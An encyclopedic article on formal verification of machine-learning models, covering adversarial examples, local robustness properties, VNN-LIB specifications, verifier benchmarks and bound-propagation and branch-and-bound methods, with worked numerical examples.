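# Formal verification of machine learning models and local robustness certification

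## What formal verification of machine learning sets out to do

Researchers in formal verification of machine learning try to prove mathematically that a trained model behaves as specified on every input in a given set. The usual alternative is to test the model by running it on many individual inputs and counting the mistakes. The field grew out of formal methods, the use of logic and mathematics to establish that software or hardware is correct, and most of its work concerns neural networks. The most studied property is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input.

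Without that property, a small change to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but outputs "wombat" after someone adds so little noise that the two pictures look the same to a person.

A classifier is a function that takes an input (here, the list of numbers that encodes the picture) and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a numerical score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is correct as long as the margin is positive, and in the panda example the noise made it negative.

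Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, meaning an input that the model gets wrong after someone makes a small, deliberate change to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found these changes by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. "Small" is meant to capture changes that a person would not notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it as a short distance between the original and altered inputs, treated as lists of numbers, which lets researchers prove theorems about it.

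### Why a million passed tests leave the question open

Suppose an engineer makes a million randomly altered copies of the original panda image and finds that the network labels every one correctly. These tests don't rule out a small change that would make the network mislabel the image, and a toy calculation shows why.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. In a simplified classifier, the margin of "panda" over "wombat" is a weighted sum of those numbers, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the margin on this picture is 1. Moving every number by 0.01, up or down at random, typically shifts the margin by only about 0.04, because the effects mostly cancel. In a million random trials the shift will almost certainly never reach 0.25, so all the tests pass. But if every number moves by the same 0.01 in the direction that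 lowers the margin, the 150,528 changes of 0.0001 add up to about 15, and the margin drops from 1 to about −14.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave enough like weighted sums, even though they are not weighted sums. They used this view to develop a fast way to generate adversarial examples.

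If none of a million independent random copies fails, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for copies drawn that way is below about three in a million. But an attacker does not draw at random, and the inputs an attacker wants may be so rare that no feasible number of random draws would find one.

Testing with an attack, a program that searches for bad inputs as Szegedy and colleagues did, is much better than testing at random, but its errors always overstate robustness. The organisers of a 2021 workshop at ATVA, a conference on automated verification, described attack results as an empirical upper bound on robustness. If an attack breaks 40 pictures out of 100, at most 60 are robust, and a later attack may break 20 more. Establishing that at least a certain number are robust requires a proof.

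### What a verifier does, and what its answers mean

A proof replaces the trials with an argument about the worst case. For the weighted sum, if each number changes by at most ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is about 1,505. When ε is 0.0005, the margin can fall by at most about 0.75, so it stays above 0.24 for every picture in that region, including those never tested.

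A network with hidden layers transforms its input nonlinearly, so no single multiplication gives the worst case. A verifier is a program for this harder case that takes a network and a property and returns one of three answers: proved, violated or unknown. As Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, the property consists of a precondition on the input ("within this distance of this picture") and a postcondition on the output ("the label is still panda"). The verifier usually searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

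A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when the property is false. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Either property is of little use alone, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "proved" is complete by this definition.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) recalls Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it is correct. Tools for verifying ordinary software therefore have to give up full automation, generality, or completeness. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement of every formal method. Sound and complete verifiers do exist for neural networks, because a typical classifier has no loops and a fixed size, and for common designs its behaviour splits into a finite number of simple cases. However,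 verification can be slow, and Dolcetti and colleagues estimate that even simple analyses take anywhere from a few seconds to days.

When a sound verifier returns "proved", no input in the region breaks the property. The proof covers only that region and a network with those exact weights, so it has to be done again after retraining. It does not show that the label is right. If a network mistakes a photograph of a wombat for a panda, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby input. Urban and Miné caution that tools for ordinary software are sometimes sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that calculates with exact real numbers where the actual machine rounds. They ask toolmakers to state such limits openly.

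A result of "violated" requires much less trust because it should come with a counterexample, a concrete input in the region for which the property fails. Anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If the property is local robustness and the network classified the original input correctly, the counterexample is an adversarial example. It doesn't show how many other failures lie nearby or whether a camera would ever produce one.

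"Unknown" is the answer people most often misread. Most fast verifiers compute a guaranteed lower limit on the margin across the whole region, and this limit is usually pessimistic. For example, the true minimum might be 0.3, which means the network is robust there, while the computed limit is −0.9. The verifier cannot prove the property, and it cannot produce a counterexample because none exists, so it returns "unknown". It gives the same answer when it runs out of time. "Unknown" therefore reflects the limits of the verifier and its time budget, and doesn't show whether the network is robust. In the older literature on software, this is called a false alarm, because tools there tend to report whatever they cannot prove as a possible error.

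### Two routes to a local guarantee

The methods described so far give exact proofs by analyzing the network itself. Randomized smoothing, a second approach, does not examine the network's internals. It adds random noise to the picture, records the label the network gives, repeats this many thousands of times and returns the most common label. This procedure defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, built on the original, or base, classifier. If the most common label has a large enough share of the results, a theorem gives a radius around the picture within which the smoothed classifier's label cannot change. The program estimates that share from a finite sample, so there is a small probability, which the user fixes in advance, that the radius is wrong.

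Researchers use the term certification for both exact proofs and smoothing. The term fits both because each makes a claim about every input within a stated distance, including inputs from future attacks, and neither relies on a failed search for a bad input. Someone who receives a certificate still needs to know which function it is about, which region it covers and how it could be wrong. An exact proof is about the network, and it can be wrong if the verifier has a bug or ignores rounding. A smoothing certificate is about the majority vote, and an unlucky sample can make it wrong even when all the software is correct. If a company certifies the vote but ships the network without it, the certificate does not apply to the product.

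### What the research community says it wants

Certification has an older meaning in aviation, where an authority certifies that an aircraft's software may fly. Much of this field's ambition comes from aviation. Urban and Miné call the record of formal methods in avionics a "golden standard" for machine learning to live up to. Aircraft makers traditionally relied on huge test campaigns and reviews, which already accounted for more than half the cost of software development. In the 2010s, a revision of the international standard, DO-178C, allowed formal proof as part of the evidence. Astrée, a tool used in industry, checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses, with very few false alarms.

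Conventional program verification does not carry over directly to machine learning. A programming language defines what counts as a run-time error, but nobody has written down what makes a picture a picture of a panda, so there is no overall specification to check a classifier against. Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the classifier's answer stay the same near one example, which may be much of the reason it has attracted so much work.

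Researchers in this field have met mostly at workshops, and their stated aims are fairly consistent. In the abstract for the *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, held in 2023 at ICML, a major machine learning conference, the organisers argued that formal guarantees become "ever more important" as learned systems enter safety-critical applications. They wanted to raise awareness, bring together researchers from different backgrounds and discuss open problems. The first workshop, at ICML in 2022, covered both routes. Suman Jana gave an invited talk on verification by branch and bound, an exact proof method that splits a problem into cases, and there were posters on randomized smoothing, including one on how to keep smoothing sound when computers round numbers.

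Older meetings started from the formal-methods side. The organisers of WOLVERINE, the *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks*, described worst-case guarantees for learned systems as an open problem, and said the difficulty was getting the two fields to "speak a common language". The Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) ran alongside CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification. The International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) succeeded both workshops. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in their *Preface* to its 2025 proceedings, set it the "grand challenge of verifying the safety of AI systems". The field is still small by the standards of machine learning. The 2025 symposium received 28 submissions and accepted 13. The topics for 2026, given in DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026), list formal verification of neural networks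 separately from "statistical approaches to falsification and verification".

The verification and machine learning communities have been slow to come together. In the abstract of the talk *Formal Methods for Machine Learning* (2024), Urban complained that much verification research had involved minimal dialogue with machine learning researchers, among whom it "often goes underappreciated". Progress is more visible on a more practical aim, fair comparison. A claim that one verifier beats another means little if each team picks its own networks, file formats and computers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists objective comparison and standard tool interfaces among the purposes of the yearly contest, which SAIV hosts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,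 2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 edition ran every tool themselves on standard hardware, using ONNX as the common format for networks and VNNLIB for properties.

The organisers of WFVML, the machine learning community's own workshop on verification, proposed a third edition for December 2024 in Vancouver, alongside NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, and set a deadline for papers. The official list of that year's NeurIPS workshops does not include it, so the third edition did not take place there. The proposal also changed the workshop's name slightly, from formal verification *of* machine learning to formal verification *and* machine learning.

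### Verifying models and verifying software with AI

The new conjunction allowed for a second subject, using machine learning to prove ordinary software correct. SAIV also covers both subjects, and headlines about AI and formal verification can refer to either.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a prominent recent example of the second subject, in which Anthropic's language model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points used for automated testing and concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

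Those theorems are about conventional code, not Claude. When a language model writes a proof about software, a small trusted program can check each step, so the model's general reliability matters little. Researchers who verify a classifier are instead checking the learned model itself. Somebody could prove, by Anthropic's methods or others, that the program running an image classifier never crashes on any picture, but it would still label the altered panda a wombat.

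## Writing down the property to be proved

A verifier needs the property as a formula. Let f(x) be the label the classifier returns for input x, and let ‖x′ − x‖ be the distance between x and a changed input x′. Local robustness at x with radius ε is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

The set of all such x′ is the perturbation region, or ball, around x.

Labels are awkward to calculate with because they jump from one to the next, whereas the scores behind them change smoothly enough to put limits on. Let s_j(x′) be the network's score for label j, and let c be the label that should stay on top. The property then becomes

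min over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ s_c(x′) − max over j ≠ c of s_j(x′) ] > 0.

The property holds when the smallest margin anywhere in the region is positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses this formulation, which reduces the problem to finding the sign of one minimum. The weighted-sum classifier from the previous section had a margin of 1 on the panda picture. Its smallest margin in the region is 1 − 1,505ε, so the property holds for every ε below about 0.00066. For a real network, finding or bounding that minimum is the hard part.

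### Distances and pixel values

The formula works with any distance, but researchers mostly use two. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For example, a picture with only two pixels can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one pixel's brightness on each axis. The pictures within ℓ∞ distance ε of it fill a square with sides of length 2ε centred on that point, while those within ℓ2 distance ε fill a disc of radius ε with the same centre.

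With thousands of pixels, the square becomes a box in which every number can change by the full ε at once, while the ℓ2 ball limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 numbers. If each ranges from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets one of them change by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each. Exact verifiers mostly use ℓ∞ because a box is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each number, while the standard form of randomized smoothing gives ℓ2 radii.

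Radii such as 2/255 and 8/255 come from the way computers store pictures. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 before passing it to the network. A radius of 2/255 lets every value move by up to two levels, so 100 can become anything from 98 to 102. With 8/255, it can range from 92 to 108. Ladner and colleagues list both radii in a 2026 competition benchmark on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. Even counting only whole levels, a radius of 2/255 gives each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers up to five possible values, and the number of possible pictures has more than 2,000 digits.

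Many programs rescale the values a second time, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 in the picture becomes a change of 8/255 at the network's input. An engineer who overlooks this and writes 2/255 into the property certifies a quarter of the intended radius. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that this rescaling usually happens outside the network file, and that the usual property file does not mention it.

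### Handing the property to a verifier

The verifier receives two files. The first, in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, contains the network's operations and weights. The second is written in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and specifies the property by describing what would count as a counterexample.

Take a toy classifier with two pixels and three labels: panda (0), wombat (1) and koala (2). The original picture has the values 0.50 and 0.20, the network calls it a panda, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.01. Apart from a line giving the version number, the property in VNN-LIB 2.0 looks like this:

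```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.49) (<= X[0,0] 0.51)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.19) (<= X[0,1] 0.21)))
(assert (or  (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The first two assertions keep the picture inside the box. The last one requires wombat or koala to score at least as high as panda. The verifier looks for an input that meets all three. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the network is robust inside the box. If it returns "satisfiable", it has found a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe negating the property in this way as solving the dual problem.

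This reversal is easy to get wrong, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people have to do it by hand. If the last line of the file above had "and" instead of "or", the verifier would search for a picture on which wombat and koala both score at least as high as panda. It could then return "unsatisfiable" for a network that labels some nearby picture a wombat, because the proof would be correct but for a much weaker property.

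Such slips are harder to spot in long files. VNN-COMP, the yearly verifier competition, has used the VNN-LIB format since its second edition, and version 1.0 of the format required a separate variable and limits for every input number. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property, for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes, that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

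Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list more serious faults in the old version. It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It had no types, so a file could not state whether the verifier should use exact real numbers or the rounded numbers a computer uses. Nobody had defined precisely which mathematical problem a file stood for. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people who wanted to compare two networks first merged them into one file, and the file they verified was no longer the one they deployed.

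Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each file means, which Roy and colleagues checked for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. A file can declare several networks, or several copies of one network, and can constrain the values of hidden neurons. The type "real" in the toy example explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. An author who uses it accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

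Ladner and colleagues also count nonlinear operations among the additions. The new grammar lets an author multiply variables together, though Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic as the same as in version 1.0. The grammar has no sines or cosines, so the makers of a competition benchmark on power grids, which needs both, built that part of the property into the network.

A remaining weakness lies outside the language, in ONNX, which has no formal definition. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. Roy and colleagues worked around this by listing what any network format must define before a VNN-LIB file has a meaning, so the gap is at least explicit. Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version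 2.0 file, although some verifiers fell back on the old format when they could not read something in the new one.

### Choosing the label, the inputs, the distance and the radius

A correct file can still state a property that is not worth proving. Whoever writes it must first choose which label c should stay on top. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use the label the network gives to the original input, so their property requires an unchanged answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the true label, so theirs requires a correct answer. The two properties are the same when the network classifies the original input correctly. When it doesn't, the unchanged-answer version may certify a wrong answer, while the correct-answer version fails immediately because the original input is already a counterexample. Certified accuracy, the share of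 test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, requires the true label. A deployed product receives inputs without true labels, so its operator can only require an unchanged answer.

Cordeiro and colleagues use a third version, in which the vector of scores may move by at most a small δ. The label can still flip under this property, for example if panda scores 0.51, wombat scores 0.49 and δ is 0.05. A large increase in panda's score would violate the property even though the label stays the same.

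Each proof covers one ball, so the choice of inputs matters. Ideally a specification would cover exactly the inputs the network will meet in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small balls around known examples. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) tested this substitute on MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits, and found that certified balls around the training images contained 0% of the test images. In one example, the training image closest to a test image of a "1" has an adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, and the test image is further away. Any ball big enough to reach the test image would also contain the adversarial example, so no verifier could certify it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a follow-up,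 calls the approach "extremely overfitted".

Geng and colleagues propose defining the region by the network's behaviour. For each digit, they record which hidden neurons are on and which are off for nearly all training images of that digit. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every input with this pattern that digit's label. The patterns that were successfully verified covered up to 84% of the test images. This is a big gain in coverage, but the region now depends on the network being verified, and an input with the pattern for "0" is not guaranteed to be a zero. With the loosest patterns, 967 of the 980 test zeros matched the pattern for "0", but so did 20 images of other digits. Stricter patterns reduce these false matches but also miss more images of the correct digit.

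A radius can also be too small to include any picture but the original. The weighted-sum classifier was verified at ε = 0.0005, but the smallest possible change to a stored colour value is 1/255, or about 0.004. If the classifier receives pictures exactly as stored, its certified region contains only the original.

If the radius is too large, the ball contains images whose true label differs from the original's, and the property requires the classifier to mislabel them. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 contains the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can label a "3" and a "5" correctly and be robust around both.

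Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a certified radius can include images whose correct label has changed. They took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 and looked for images within that radius that people would read as a different digit. Their program searched for an image of another digit that was close to the original after small shifts and rotations, then used it as a guide for altering the original. They also altered some images by hand. Human labellers chose a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified classifier agreed with the labellers on 60% of the automatic set and 12% of the handmade set. Its certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that it would still answer "3" after the image had become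 a "5".

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already found, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this kind of failure than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because no one had yet achieved robustness at such large radii on any other image task. For colour photographs, a radius of 2/255 is more likely to be too small to matter than too large.

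Changing the distance does not remove the dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph to produce a second picture at the same ℓ2 distance from it. The noisy picture still showed a goldfinch. A perfect distance would always put two pictures with the same true label closer together than two with different labels. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with it and one labelled example of each class, you could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 are therefore approximations, and the radius has to be small enough for the approximation to hold.

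### Properties over operating ranges

When the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can often state a property without starting from an example. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks used to advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and selects the one with the lowest score.

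The engineers who designed the software wrote the ten properties. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

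A proof of property 3 covers a whole class of encounters in terms a pilot can understand. However, the standard files given to the verifier state the property in rescaled numbers instead of feet, because the networks expect rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap. Alberti and colleagues closed it by writing the rescaling into the property itself, but the extra calculation made PyRAT, one of the leading verifiers, run out of time on many of the properties.

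The aerospace company Collins supplied a benchmark with both kinds of property. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor data. The "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie within given limits whenever the readings lie within given ranges. The robustness and monotonicity properties are local. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in only one direction as the readings shift steadily one way, and the benchmark tests this for shifts of 5% to 20% from one recorded point. This requirement is more informative than an unchanged answer, but it still covers only readings near that point.

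Of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, a set of neural safety certificates, has the widest coverage. Each certificate is a network that marks some states of a machine as safe. The verifier has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety limits, and that the controller never takes the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays within the limits. The proof has to cover the entire bounded state space, which is feasible partly because the nine control tasks have only two to six state variables. It also relies on a model of how the machine moves, so the guarantee may not hold for the real machine if that model is inaccurate.

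Some properties compare two runs of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) deals with global robustness, which requires that any two sufficiently close inputs, wherever they lie, give similar outputs. A useful classifier's labels have to change somewhere, so it can't give every close pair the same label, and definitions have to allow some exceptions. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a definition that allows the label to change close to the boundary between two classes.

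### Realistic changes to a picture

Researchers have also tried to replace the box of pixel changes with changes a camera would produce. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, which let a program compute the view from any camera position. The property is that the network's label, one of 20, stays the same while the camera moves or turns slightly. The movements are tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of 0.00001 metres along one axis, which a camera carried at walking pace covers in under ten millionths of a second.

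In the competition version, the region is again a box, in which each pixel varies independently between the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. A proof for the box therefore covers every camera position in the range, but a counterexample may be a picture that no camera position would produce.

Another benchmark avoids this by attaching an image generator to the front of the classifier and treating the two as one network. The verifier then varies the generator's settings, which control the slant of a handwritten digit, so every image in the region is one the generator can make. The proof does not address whether real slanted handwriting looks like these images.

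Text raises the same difficulty. In the safeNLP benchmark, a program produces reworded versions of a sentence, converts each to a list of 30 numbers and finds the smallest box that contains all the lists. Points in that box need not correspond to any sentence.

### Whether the field proves the right things

Alberti and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on a narrow set of properties, especially local robustness, and that there is an "urgent need" for languages that can express more. They attribute this focus to the lack of a full specification for images and text. Local robustness doesn't require one, because a network, an example and a number ε are enough to define a property to prove. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the field has prioritized efficient algorithms over languages for stating properties.

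The usual reply is that there is no better property to write down for images. Geng and colleagues make the strongest version of this argument, claiming that specifying correct behaviour on the input space by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task directly. If someone could write a formula that picks out exactly the pictures of pandas, they could use the formula to classify images and would not need the network.

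That is a good defence for image classifiers, but not for the rest of the field. Engineers can require that a lifetime estimate moves in the right direction, or that a compressed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original, without defining a category such as "panda". For aircraft and controllers, they have already written properties that people in their trade can read and dispute. Using local robustness in those areas is a choice, so the criticism seems fair.

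Existing verifiers may still fail to prove a property that a more expressive language can state. Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR, a platform that translates properties written in one expressive language for several existing verifiers, and tried it on two properties involving pairs of networks. For two networks in sequence, one verifier rejected the property and two others timed out after an hour. Every verifier they tried timed out on the other property, which was that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125.

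## Proving a region safe by bounds and case splits

Most fast verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and a positive bound proves the region safe. When the bound is negative, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases that are easier to bound and repeats the process on each one.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so the region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The hidden neurons receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Each applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The margin is

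m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

A person can solve this example by hand. If both neurons have positive inputs, the two ReLU terms add up to 2x1. If only one does, they add up to x1 + |x2|. Neither sum can exceed 2 inside the square, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and the network is robust.

The same argument gives the exact radius, the distance at which the margin first reaches zero. In a square of radius r, the ReLU terms add up to at most 2r, so the margin reaches zero at r = 1.25. The exact radius in ℓ2 distance is also 1.25. In a disc of radius r, x1 + |x2| is at most about 1.41r, but 2x1 still reaches 2r at the point (r, 0), so the margin reaches zero at (1.25, 0).

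### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, replaces each input and neuron value in the network with a range. To get the lower end of a weighted sum, the program uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to get the upper end. ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

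In the small network, z1 and z2 both have the range [−2, 2], so both neurons have outputs in [0, 2]. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is sound, but it doesn't prove the region safe, because it allows both neurons to output 2 at once. That can't happen, since the first neuron outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same x1 and x2.

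The error from using intervals grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier across two graphics processors and, to reduce communication between them, used intervals for some of the ranges inside the network. This changed the final bounds by between 2.5 and 6 on networks with four layers of 256 neurons, and by more than 700 on networks with six layers.

### Straight-line bounds

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It starts from the range [l, u] of the number z that a neuron receives. If l is at least 0, ReLU outputs z. If u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Researchers call neurons in either case stable. Neurons with l below 0 and u above 0 are unstable. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe unstable neurons as the main source of imprecision, since the verifier can't determine which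 half of ReLU applies.

For an unstable neuron, the graph of ReLU between l and u is flat up to 0 and then rises. Its end points are (l, 0) and (u, u). The straight line through them has slope u/(u − l), and because the graph bends upwards it never rises above that line. This gives an upper limit that is linear in z:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

From below, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1.

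In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so each upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which equals x1 + 2 because x2 cancels. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − x1, which has a minimum of −0.5 over the square. The cancellation makes this bound 1 higher than the interval bound, but it is still negative.

For deeper networks, the program works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with the neuron's upper line if its weight is negative and its lower line if its weight is positive. This gives a weighted sum of the values those neurons receive. Those values are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the program can repeat the step until only the network's inputs remain. For an ℓ∞ ball, it then finds the minimum as for the weighted-sum classifier,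 by subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the value at the centre. For an ℓ2 ball, it uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights instead. The program usually gets the ranges [l, u] for neurons in later layers by running the same procedure on each neuron as if it were the output.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each neuron's activation function between two lines and also covers smooth functions such as the sigmoid. For each ReLU neuron whose input can range from a negative l to a positive u, CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin, an older method and a special case of CROWN, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

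If the two lines have equal slopes, they enclose a parallelogram, and the set of a layer's possible outputs becomes a zonotope, which a program can store as a centre plus a list of independent "noise" terms, each between −1 and 1. Here the first two terms are the inputs, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The first neuron's output lies between z1/2 and z1/2 + 1, so the program writes it as z1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e3, where e3 is a new term for the unknown error. It does the same for the second neuron with e4. The margin becomes 1.5 − e1 − 0.5e3 − 0.5e4, which lies between −0.5 and 3.5. The lower end equals the straight-line limit because it depends only on the upper lines. The competition tools PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes.

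CROWN's fixed rule often doesn't choose the best lower slope. Suppose a network's output includes ReLU(z) − z/2, with z between −2 and 2. The true minimum of this expression is 0. A lower slope of 0 or 1 gives a limit of −1, while a slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0. α-CROWN refines CROWN by adjusting every lower slope to improve the limit, using gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the limit is sound whenever the program stops. Tuning the lower slopes doesn't help in the small network, because both neurons enter the margin with a negative sign and only their upper lines affect the limit.

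### Splitting a neuron into its two cases

A ReLU neuron's output is a linear function of its input z on each side of z = 0. If the program treats z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, the output is exactly 0 in the first and exactly z in the second, so the program no longer needs a line to bound the output from above.

When the first neuron in the small network is off, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The upper line for the second neuron is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which proves this case.

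When the first neuron is on, its output is exactly x1 + x2. The program still uses the upper line for the second neuron, (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, so the limit is 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2. At (1, 1) this is −0.5, no better than before the split. The program therefore splits the second neuron within this case. If the second neuron is off, the margin is 2.5 − (x1 + x2), which is at least 0.5. If it is on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x1, which is also at least 0.5. Every case now has a positive limit, and together the cases cover the whole square, so the network is robust.

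This procedure is called branch and bound. In Ren and colleagues' description, the program keeps a queue of cases that starts with only the original problem. It takes a case from the queue, computes a lower bound, and discards the case if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the case on an undecided neuron and adds the two new cases to the queue. If the queue empties, the property is proved. Once every neuron in a case is decided, the network is linear on a region with flat sides, so a linear program can find the exact minimum and the input that attains it. If that minimum is negative, the property is false. The method is complete because there are only finitely many cases.

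A program can also split the input region. Cutting the square along x2 = 0 shrinks the neurons' ranges, which raises the straight-line limit to about −0.17 on each half. Cutting each half again gives four horizontal strips, with limits of 0.2 on the inner two and 0.1 on the outer two. These are all positive, so the proof is complete. Splitting inputs suits networks like those of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because they have only five inputs. It works less well for photographs, which have thousands, because splitting a few of them hardly shrinks the region.

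Splitting a neuron also constrains the inputs. In the case where the first neuron is off, x1 + x2 is at most 0, but ordinary bound propagation still minimises over the whole square. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) uses this constraint through a multiplier β. Suppose the expression to be minimised in that case is 1.5 − x1 − x2. Its minimum over the whole square is −0.5, at (1, 1), which is outside the case. For any β of at least 0, the term β(x1 + x2) is never positive inside the case, so adding it cannot raise the expression there. The minimum of the new expression over the whole square is therefore a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1 the new expression is 1.5 everywhere, so the lower bound rises from −0.5 to 1.5.

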